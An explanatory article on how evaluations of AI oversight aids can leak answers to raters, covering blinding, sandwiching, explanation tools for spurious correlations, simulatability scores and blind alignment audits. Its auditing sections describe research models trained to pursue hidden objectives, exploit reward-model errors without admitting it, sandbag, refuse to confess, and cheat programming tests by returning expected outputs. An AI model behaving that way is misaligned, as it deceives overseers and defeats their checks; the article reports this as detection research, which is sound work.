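# Evaluations of oversight aids that quietly give evaluators the answer

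## What does it mean for a study to give its evaluators the answer?

An oversight aid is any tool or procedure that helps a person judge an AI system or its output. Some aids explain a model's decision, critique its work or look up evidence for its claims. In another, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers build these aids for cases where people cannot tell on their own whether an AI output is right, but they have to test them on cases whose answers somebody already knows. If the people being tested also get that knowledge, an aid can look more useful than it will be to people without it.

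In an everyday case of code review, a programmer asks an AI model for code, and a second person reads it before it goes into use. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives an example in which a model was asked to write a function that opens a file only if the file is inside a directory named "/safedir". The model's code checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. This looks right on a quick reading, but it is insecure because the path to a directory called "/safedir-old" begins with the same characters, and a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) can also lead outside "/safedir". CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to write critiques, quoted the faulty line and described both problems. A reviewer who had missed them now has a specific claim to check, which is usually easier than searching a whole program for an unknown fault.

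Reviewers want such help partly because of the volume of code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of code changes per reviewer roughly doubled, automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure across organizations and warns of fatigue and of shallow or skipped reviews. More time would not solve everything. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code that contained bugs. Although the contractors spent around fifty minutes on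 each example, AI critics caught substantially more of the bugs. The contractors lacked knowledge that some of the code required, such as familiarity with a particular software library.

### The need for known answers

To test whether a critic helps, researchers compare how often reviewers reach correct verdicts with and without it. This requires a ground truth, the answer the researchers treat as correct. Once the critic is deployed, nobody can supply the ground truth when the reviewer is judging, because if somebody could, the reviewer would hardly need the critic.

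Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) met this difficulty in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which describes an AI code reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own software. They tested it on faults that people had already confirmed, so they could count how many it found again. When it raised a new point, the test could not show whether the point was correct, and a person had to check. In live use, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but a change shows only that the programmer found the comment convincing. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since a team may begin to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

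Researchers need cases with known answers to score a study. They may plant errors, collect errors that someone caught earlier, or use exam questions with an answer key. Using such cases is fine unless the answers get from the scorers to the evaluators.

### Who builds the case, who judges and who scores

A study of an oversight aid involves three jobs. A case builder prepares each item and establishes its ground truth. A rater judges the item with the aid, and the study measures that judgement. A scorer then compares the judgement with the ground truth.

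In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini model and obtained a label for each, "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", from high-quality human raters. A different group of people, recruited online, then rated sentences without seeing the labels. They searched the web and, in some conditions, also had material from an AI fact-checking assistant. The researchers scored these ratings against the labels after the ratings were in. Some labels may be wrong, since people produced them, but that is a separate problem from showing the labels to the evaluators.

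In other studies, the same person does two of the jobs. The contractors who inserted bugs into code for CriticGPT's training also compared critiques of that code, and OpenAI notes that they could easily tell when a critique had caught their bug. This arrangement works well for checking whether a critique names the bug, but it gives little information about whether a reviewer who didn't already know about the bug would believe the critique, or would pick out the true comment from several false ones.

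An answer leak is information about the correct answer that raters have in a study but would not have in deployment. If the fact-checking assistant correctly labels a sentence "Inaccurate", the rater gets the answer from the aid, just as a user would, so this is not a leak. But if the researchers mention that half of the sentences are false, that is a leak, because no user could know this. It is a leak even though it doesn't tell the rater whether any particular sentence is false.

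Keeping the answer from raters is a form of blinding, a term from medicine. In a drug trial, blinding means concealing which treatment each patient receives. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) explains that blinding patients and medical staff reduces differences in care, while blinding the people who assess outcomes reduces differences in measurement. In a study of an oversight aid, blinding means concealing the correct answer, or the nature of the fault, from raters until they have judged.

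Research on diagnostic tests offers a closer parallel than drug trials do. In these studies, a clinician reads the result of a new test, and researchers compare that reading with a trusted reference diagnosis. Reviewers of such research often use a checklist called QUADAS. As *Clinical value of a plasma Epstein–Barr virus DNA assay in the diagnosis* summarises it, the checklist includes whether those who read the new test were blind to the reference result and whether they had the clinical data that would be available in practice. Researchers can fail the second criterion by hiding too much. *Methodological Deficits in Diagnostic Research Using ‘-Omics’ Technologies* describes a study of a genetic test for finding where a tumour began, in which the investigators who read the test did not know the reference diagnosis, the patient's sex or the tumour's pathology. Concealing the diagnosis was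 necessary, but concealing the other details was "over blinding", because a clinician would have had them. Similarly, a study that withholds the programmer's original request from a code reviewer, or forbids running the code, is unrealistic because it gives the reviewer too little information, whereas a leak gives too much.

### What counts as the answer

The answer is whatever the study asks the rater to find, and the rater must not know it beforehand. In fact-checking, it is whether the sentence is true, while in other studies it is something about the model.

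Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a model that checks knee X-rays for signs of arthritis. The engineer does not know that the model has learned to rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Here the answer is the specific fault, reliance on the tag. The engineer could know the correct diagnosis for every X-ray and still not know about this fault. A rater who has heard about the tag only needs to confirm a suspicion, which is much easier than finding the fault without a hint.

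In a third kind of study, the answer is the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. These studies measure simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict what a model will do. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out that an explanation can directly restate the output. A rater who reads "the runner will be exhausted" can name the model's choice, "exhaustion", without understanding how the model reached it. Users do see explanations in actual use, but a person who wants to anticipate a model's behaviour on a new case has no explanation of that behaviour to read, because the model has not yet acted.

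### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is an experimental design that lets researchers measure an aid without leaking the answer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* from an earlier proposal. The name refers to a model that knows more about the task than the non-experts but less than the experts.

The non-experts work with the model and the aid to try to get reliable results from a system they cannot simply trust. They may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded. The experts take part only after that, when they evaluate what the non-experts achieved and compare it with what expert supervision would have produced. Bowman and colleagues give the example of medical advice, in which people without clinical training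 try to make a language model give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature, and clinicians then assess the outcome.

The design puts the non-experts in a position future overseers may face, with a capable model and no straightforward way to check it. The researchers can still discover mistakes by using the experts' knowledge. The researchers may repeat the exercise many times while they improve a technique, but they want one that people can apply correctly on the first attempt, with no expert to correct them afterwards. Of the three jobs, the non-experts do the rating and the experts do the scoring. The experts' knowledge is used to score the raters' answers and is not shared with the raters.

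A cheaper version replaces the experts with an existing answer key. This suits multiple-choice questions, but researchers can no longer compare results directly with the best supervision an expert could give. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the fuller version, applying it to software development. The user can neither fully specify nor reliably verify the program, and the expert evaluator takes no part in producing it.

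A sandwiching design does not by itself keep the answers from evaluators. In their own sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, which they call a compromise with no counterpart in real oversight.

### Routes by which the answer reaches raters

Feedback of that kind is one of several routes.

| Route | What the rater has in the study |
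|---|---|
| Being told the fault | The flaw, or the kind of flaw, that the researchers planted |
| An explanation that states the output | The very prediction that the rater is supposed to work out |
| Feedback after each item | The correct answers to all earlier items |
| A reference description of the error | A written account of the known error, beside the critique to be graded |
| A shortlist known to contain the truth | Assurance that one of the options on offer is correct |
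| A known error rate | How often the AI is right on this set of items |
| Prior knowledge | Facts that settle the study's items but would not settle the harder ones in deployment |

The last three are easy to overlook because no one hands the rater an answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debate judges chose between two answers to a question about a story, exactly one of which was correct. A judge who could rule out one answer therefore knew the other was correct. Someone comparing two proposals from AI systems in real work cannot reason this way, since they may both be wrong.

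Telling evaluators the model's error rate is a more doubtful case. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that the model was correct most of the time, but not all of the time. Many users know this much about a product they use often, so such a loose statement arguably passes the day-of-use test. An exact error rate for the study's own questions would fail it, and even the loose statement is hard to justify for a new system working on problems that no one can check.

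Prior knowledge is different because raters bring it with them instead of getting it from the researchers. It matters when the study's questions are easier for people than the questions in deployment will be. A rater can then score well without evaluating the model's reasoning, by answering from memory where possible and accepting the model's word elsewhere. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues' experiment and concluded that the good results were probably due partly to knowledge that the participants had and the model lacked.

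### When a leak inflates the result

Finding a leak in a study does not by itself show that the result is too high. Raters may ignore the information, or be unable to use it, or reach the same verdict they would have reached anyway. It also matters which raters it helps. Suppose that, with no leak, raters judge correctly at a rate *u* without the aid and *a* with it, so that the true benefit is *a − u*. Suppose further that the leak adds *d*<sub>u</sub> to the unaided rate and *d*<sub>a</sub> to the aided one. The researchers then measure

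(*a* + *d*<sub>a</sub>) − (*u* + *d*<sub>u</sub>),

which exceeds the true benefit by *d*<sub>a</sub> − *d*<sub>u</sub>. If the leak helps both groups equally, each accuracy figure is too high but the benefit comes out right. If it helps unaided raters more, the aid looks worse than it is.

Whether feedback that reveals the answers inflates a result depends on the details of the study. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants finished all their questions with the assistant before they began the ones without it, so anything lasting they learned from the revealed answers would have helped them in the unaided condition and made the assistant look less useful. They also showed little sign of learning, as accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the work to the second. This evidence is weak, because there were four participants per task,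 and it cannot rule out a quick gain in the first few questions, but it gives no reason to think that the feedback produced the result.

Medicine has far more data on the general point, and the effect is uneven there too. Pitre and colleagues pooled studies that compared trials with and without blinding. When blinded and unblinded assessors judged outcomes in the same trials, the unblinded assessors reported larger benefits, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.86 (a value below 1 means that unblinded assessment overstates the benefit). For blinding of patients and staff, the ratio was 0.90, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.05 that includes no effect. These trials concealed treatments, not answers, so the figures do not carry over to oversight aids.

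The direct way to test whether an oversight aid depends on information given to raters is to give that information to some raters and withhold it from others. Adebayo and colleagues did this with planted faults, telling one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other. None of the explanation methods they tested helped the uninformed group detect the fault. Only concept activation helped the informed group, and only when the fault was visible in the image. This method measures how strongly a prediction depends on a feature the user names. Had the researchers informed everyone, they would have concluded that concept activation helps people detect visible faults, without learning that it fails when people have had no warning. Their conclusions about the other methods would have been the same.

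## Do explanations expose a model's fault to someone who has not been told of it?

An image classifier learns to use whatever in its training images helps to predict the label. If one hospital treats most of the severe cases and prints its name on its radiographs, the name predicts severity, and a model may rely on it instead of the anatomy. Researchers call such a feature a spurious signal because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to what the label describes. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe real medical cases in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*. One pneumonia model relied on markers that differed between hospitals, and some cancer models relied on staining patterns particular to a scanner or laboratory. An accuracy test often misses such a fault because the test images come from the same collection as the training images,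 so the signal works on them too, and accuracy drops only on images from elsewhere.

Explanation tools might reveal the fault before then. Adebayo and colleagues studied three kinds of tool and warned only some of their raters about possible signals.

- **Feature attribution** scores each pixel for its contribution to the model's output and usually displays the scores as a heatmap. The simplest version measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages that measurement over many noisy copies of the image.
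- **Concept activation**, in the version known as TCAV, starts from a set of images that the user has chosen to represent a concept, such as images with hospital tags. A simple classifier learns to separate the model's internal representations of these images from its representations of others, which gives a direction that stands for the concept. TCAV then measures how sensitive the model's score for a class is to movement in that direction.
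- **Training-point ranking** orders the training images by how much each one influenced the model's error on a particular test image.

These tools can all show that a model relies on a tag, but only if the user first makes the right choice. With a heatmap, the user must choose an image that contains the tag and ask for an explanation of the class that the tag predicts. With TCAV, the user must think of the tag as a concept worth testing. With training-point ranking, the user must pick a test image that has a tag and then notice that the top-ranked training images have one too.

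### Measuring explanations against a planted fault

In one task, Adebayo and colleagues trained models to sort radiographs of children's hands into five age bands. To plant a fault in one model, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto every pre-puberty radiograph in the training set, then trained the model in the ordinary way. They trained other models on images with vertical stripes or a blurred background. They repeated this with knee radiographs and photographs of dogs.

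Training on contaminated data does not always make a model faulty, so they also measured each model's reliance on the signal. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the affected class, then measured the share that the model reassigned to that class. They treated a model as faulty if the share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

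They then compared explanations of faulty and normal models in three ways.

- The **known-signal measure** is the similarity between the faulty model's explanation of an image with the signal and an ideal explanation that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- The **cause-for-concern measure** is the similarity between the faulty and normal models' explanations of images without the signal. A high value is bad, because someone who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
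- The **false-alarm measure** is the similarity between the two models' explanations of images with the signal. A high value is bad, because a normal model then looks faulty.

For heatmaps, the researchers used an index of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are some of their values for the hand radiographs. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method.

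| Measure | Gradient, tag | Guided backpropagation, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The heatmaps marked a known tag fairly well but hardly marked a known blur. Guided backpropagation marked the tag best, but its heatmaps were similar whether or not the model relied on the tag, with a similarity of 0.75. This supports Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that heatmaps do not reveal a tag that the user does not know about. The gradient method's similarity of 0.37 supports the conclusion less clearly, because it is weak on their own scale, which means that heatmaps from the normal model and the model that relied on the tag did differ. But an engineer who receives a single model has no normal model to compare it with,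 and would not know which differences matter.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It distinguished faulty from normal models when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, but not the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores of faulty and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. In training-point ranking, a common sign of a good ranking is that the top training images belong to the same class as the test image. This sign was stronger in the faulty models, so a user who relied on it could trust a model more because of its fault.

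### Ratings with and without a warning

In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model, while 52 had no familiarity with the field. Some saw explanations from one of three tools, and a control condition showed only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk where Adebayo and colleagues report a statistically significant result.

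| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training-point ranking | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the warned participants who had TCAV rejected the faulty model. Warned participants who had SmoothGrad or training-point ranking gave it a midpoint rating, even though they knew what sort of thing to look for. The warning alone was not enough either, since warned participants without an explanation rated the faulty model 4 and the normal one 3.

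The medians also allow a more favorable reading of the explanations. Unwarned participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, while those without explanations rated both the same. The explanations may therefore have raised some doubt, although a lower rating does not show that anyone had found the signal. Warned participants with TCAV rated both models lower than unwarned ones did, so the gap between the models remained one point. General suspicion may therefore explain part of the rejection. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, but they show that the warning changed the verdict of participants using TCAV.

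### When is a hint fair?

Whether the warning leaks the answer depends on what the tool is for. TCAV tests a suspicion that its users must supply, even in deployment, so it is fair to tell raters which fault to suspect and see whether they can confirm it. If someone claims that a tool finds faults nobody suspected, the same warning gives raters part of what the tool is supposed to find.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar distinction for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. In some tasks the researcher names the concept at the start, for example by asking whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Simpler methods did better than sparse autoencoders in large evaluations of this kind, one of which covered 113 tasks. In other tasks the researcher wants to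 discover the concept, for example which themes in a headline predict clicks. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery, and that poor results with known concepts are little evidence against them. By the same reasoning, good results with known concepts are little evidence that a tool can discover unknown ones.

The line is less sharp in practice because users already know something about likely faults. Hospital tags are a familiar problem, so a careful auditor of a radiology model might bring a checklist that includes them. Giving raters that checklist would not leak the answer, but telling them that the tag is the suspect would. The difference matters partly because long checklists produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 harmless concepts independently at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one will look suspicious is about 64%.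 A rater who has been told the one true suspect avoids these false alarms because they don't need to test the other concepts.

Adebayo and colleagues use the distinction to explain why earlier research seemed contradictory. Explanations often identified spurious signals that researchers already knew about or suspected, yet users given explanations struggled to diagnose faulty models. Delzer and Bender, however, say that audits with explanation tools have repeatedly uncovered non-obvious faults, including a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Cases like this show that auditors can discover faults this way, but not how often they succeed, because an audit that misses a fault leaves no record of the miss.

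### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the three similarity measures are very hard to interpret. They built artificial explanation tools of known quality, including an ideal one and one that produced pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the other two measures, both scored about 0.99. A reader could not tell from these scores alone that one of the tools was worthless. The problem may be worse for the simple shapes in this test than for radiographs, since Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random images. The objection also doesn't apply to Adebayo and colleagues' user study, which did not depend on the measures.

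As an alternative, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a second classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on images of simple shapes. The second classifier received explanations from 70 models of each kind, labelled as coming from a faulty or a normal model, and learned to tell them apart. Its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is chance, so it is obvious when a tool provides nothing useful. The score has a basis in information theory. If the classifier were ideal, its average loss in bits would be

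loss = 1 − *D*<sub>JS</sub>,

where *D*<sub>JS</sub> is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the explanations of faulty models differ as a group from those of normal models. It is 0 when the two groups are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for the equation to hold, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

On one set of images, the classifier identified faulty models from heatmaps with at least 98.7% accuracy for every signal. It did almost as well on images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class, where a person would see nothing wrong. On another set, its accuracy with heatmaps was 72% to 83%. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain substantial information about unknown spurious signals, often in a form that people cannot perceive.

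Unlike a user, the classifier already knew the signals, because it had learned from labelled explanations of 70 models with exactly the fault it was looking for. Nobody investigating an unsuspected fault has such examples. The result shows that a well-prepared reader can extract information about the fault from the explanations. This is compatible with the user study, in which people without preparation did not reject the faulty model.

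### Searching without a named suspect

Several newer methods are designed to generate candidate concepts so that the user doesn't have to supply them. ACE, an early example, cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts to test with TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether its segmentation step would isolate their planted signals. The step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

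Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, groups many heatmaps by similarity so that a person can look for odd strategies among the groups. Many methods for repairing a faulty model require someone to label which training images contain the spurious signal, and researchers usually assume that these labels exist. Delzer and Bender ran such methods once with the true labels and once with labels obtained through SpRAy, which shows how much the methods benefit from being given the answer. They found that SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or when very few images broke the spurious pattern, and that the need for labels hindered many of the repair methods in practice.

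Other work looks for faults that nobody planted. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a method that named suspect concepts in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. To test a concept, the researchers added it to pictures of something else. The classifier became much worse at recognising what was there and more likely to report a class that was absent. That change in behaviour is the evidence of a fault, so the check does not need a planted answer.

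In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) remove one patch of an image at a time and record how far the model's confidence falls. They divide the average influence of patches outside the object by the average influence of patches inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object. Someone has to mark where the object is, which doesn't leak the answer because a user can see a dog in a picture without knowing about the fault. The method would have trouble with a spurious signal that lies on top of the object.

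*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that isolates the audio segments that explain a classifier's decisions, has AI models describe them, and extracts the concepts that recur. People then audit the list and must decide which concepts are legitimate, so a blinded test of such a method should give raters the whole list, not only the entry the researchers know to be wrong.

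### Blind audits of language models

Research on language models has done more to hide the fault from investigators. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which one group trained a model with a hidden objective and four other teams tried to identify that objective. An information barrier separated the trainers from the auditors.

The hidden objective concerned reward models, which are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The trainers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about these errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them without ever admitting why. The model also exploited the other five, which showed that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models would score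 highly.

After a period of open investigation, the auditors received one example of the odd behaviour. They had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four teams succeeded, and their key step was finding the few training documents that described the errors. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were active when the model read about AI systems with concerning behaviour, and these features led it to the documents.

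Anthropic later found that searching the training data by meaning, using the same phrase, found those documents equally well. The team's success is therefore weak evidence of the autoencoder's value. In a harder test, researchers started from an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. The search returned only other recipes, while the autoencoder revealed features about reward-model errors. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and says its work does not yet show whether such tools are valuable in real audits.

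The barrier kept the auditors from learning what the fault was, but they still knew the model had one. An auditor in deployment may be examining a model with no fault. Giving the auditors an example is easier to defend, since users often report a symptom before anyone knows its cause.

Blind games with people are also hard to repeat, because auditors cannot forget the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), on models that deliberately underperform, involved ten models and a single team of auditors. The researchers explored several of its promising techniques, including sparse autoencoders, only after the game, when they knew the answers. They caution that "post-hoc analysis is not blinded detection".

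An AI agent can start each audit with no memory of earlier ones. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This is generous, because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess to believe.

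With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best with tools that only question the model, but in unusual ways, using many varied prompts written by a helper model. Making the model continue raw text raised success to 58.0%, making it write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%, and supplying the first words of its answer raised it to 51.6%. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone.

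Some of these tools did produce relevant evidence. One model had learned to cheat at impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, an obvious clue to anyone who knows the answer. The agent did not see its significance and asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this failure a tool-to-agent gap. While developing their tools, they had used quick checks of whether a tool's output was informative about the true behaviour. Such a check requires knowing the answer, so a tool can pass it and still fail to help an investigator who has to think of the hypothesis.

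### How the answer reaches the people who build the tools

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that audits are usually trivial for someone who roughly knows the answer, because almost all the work is in forming the right hypothesis. He adds that even when the auditor is blinded, researchers who know which faults are in the test may unintentionally write instructions or build tools that steer the auditing agent towards them.

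AuditBench illustrates the risk because its developers tuned their tools on 12 of its models. They later showcased the sparse autoencoder on one of those 12, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, where it raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8. The tuning may not have caused the gain, but the result would be stronger on a model they had not used for tuning. With two of the questioning tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

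In a reply to Marks, the researcher Fabien Roger doubts that fully blind audits matter so much. He expects most techniques to expose a given fault either nearly every time or almost never, so researchers who know the answer and try not to cheat can usually tell which will work. It seemed to him that the blind auditing game had produced no big surprises about which techniques worked. Roger may be right about a search that returns the incriminating document, but his view is harder to defend for the autoencoder features in AuditBench, which looked informative but did not help.

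### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a fault in a language model by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this leaves conspicuous marks. They gave the original and the fine-tuned model 10,000 unrelated texts and computed the average difference in internal activity,

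*δ* = *h*<sub>fine-tuned</sub> − *h*<sub>original</sub>,

at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words). When they translated this difference into words, or added it to the model's activity while it wrote, the subject of the fine-tuning appeared. A model trained on false facts about baking began to produce text about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 models with planted traits. An agent that saw the traces left by fine-tuning and could put five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. The best agent without the traces identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Broad training, like that used to turn a language model into a chatbot, left few or no traces. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces arise because all the fine-tuning examples share a subject. Mixing unrelated text into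 the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces, and when half the data was unrelated, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. However, some models also learned the planted facts less well.

A tool that reads a model's internals may therefore do well on planted faults by detecting the planting. In AuditBench, the agent's success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which group's faults are more like those that arise by accident.

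Planted faults can favour questioning as well. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who replied to Marks, notes that current models are bad at hiding secret aims, so probing their behaviour is very effective. He does not expect such probing to work on the systems that worry him most. Since planted faults may make both kinds of tool look better than they are, the ranking in AuditBench may not hold for natural faults.

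The faults in Adebayo and colleagues' image models were probably easy to detect too, because the signal marked every training image of one class and the models relied on it heavily. This makes their negative result much more informative than a positive result on such easy faults would be. If unwarned users do not reject a model with so strong a fault, they are unlikely to do better when the model relies on the signal less.

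Marks proposes testing auditors on faults that arose naturally in released models and were discovered later, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. This would avoid the traces left by planting a fault, but it would bring back the problem of prior knowledge, since auditors may have read about a well-known fault. An AI auditor whose training data ended before the fault was discovered would not have this knowledge.

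## Can an explanation pass a test by restating the model's output?

In a simulatability study, raters use explanations to predict what a model will do. Researchers can get as much ground truth as they need by running the model, so they don't have to plant a fault to test an explanation. However, most explanations mention or imply the output they explain, so a rater can often find the answer in the explanation.

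An explanation can help raters predict a model's output even if it is false. If a classifier labels a film review "positive" and the explanation is "the reviewer enjoyed the film", raters will predict the output correctly even if the model actually relied on the review's length or the name of a famous actor. Some tools reveal the output more directly. LIME, a widely used tool, approximates a model's behaviour near one input by a weighted sum of the input's features. Its explanations can include a predicted probability for the output, from which the rater can nearly always work out what the model chose.

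### Testing on cases without explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test in which restating the output does not help. It has four steps.

1. The rater studies 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's prediction, but no explanation.
2. The rater predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. The rater returns to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
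4. The rater predicts the model's output for the same new inputs again, still without explanations of them.

The gain is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2. An explanation that only repeats an output adds nothing, because the rater already saw that output in step 1. To do better in step 4, the rater has to learn something from the explanations that applies to other inputs. In three earlier studies, people saw explanations of the same items they then had to predict.

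Hase and Bansal also guarded against raters relying on prior knowledge. If a model classifies 90% of reviews correctly, a rater who ignores the model and judges the reviews well will predict about 90% of its outputs. They therefore chose test items so that the model was right on half, which reduces this strategy's score to 50%. They also made raters predict every item, because some explanation methods produce rules that cover only certain inputs, and these methods would look better than they are if raters could skip the rest.

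Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics gave over 2,100 responses on five explanation methods. On film reviews, raters began at 62.7% accuracy, which changed by −1.9 to +3.8 points after explanations, depending on the method. Each change had a margin of error of at least nine points, so a moderate benefit remains possible. On a table of personal data, where the model predicted income, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points from a baseline of 70.7%. This was one of two statistically significant results among 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance. Practice may also have contributed, since no group studied the examples a second time without explanations. Raters' opinions of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

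### Correcting the score for leakage

For explanations written in ordinary language, Hase and colleagues instead let the rater see the explanation of the test item itself, then adjusted the score for leakage. The rater, a language model called T5, predicted each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.

If the rater can predict the output from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Let *k*<sub>i</sub> be 1 for an item whose explanation leaks and 0 otherwise. Let *c*<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *e*) be 1 if the rater is correct when given both the input *x* and the explanation *e*, and let *c*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) be 1 if the rater is correct when given the input alone. The average gain within each group is

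*G*<sub>k</sub> = (1/*n*<sub>k</sub>) Σ [*c*<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *e*) − *c*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)],

where the sum runs over the *n*<sub>k</sub> items in that group. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, is the plain average of the two gains:

LAS = (*G*<sub>0</sub> + *G*<sub>1</sub>) / 2.

Here is a made-up example in which most explanations leak.

| Explanations | Share of items | Accuracy from input alone | Accuracy with explanation | Gain |
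|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80% | 70% | 98% | 28 points |
| Not leaking | 20% | 65% | 66% | 1 point |

The raw gain weights each group by its size, giving 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 1 = 22.6 points. The adjusted gain weights the groups equally, giving (28 + 1) / 2 = 14.5 points.

Hase and colleagues do not consider an explanation defective because it leaks the model's output. Explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time on a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. A leaking explanation can also contain useful reasoning, so discarding all of them would remove most of the good explanations.

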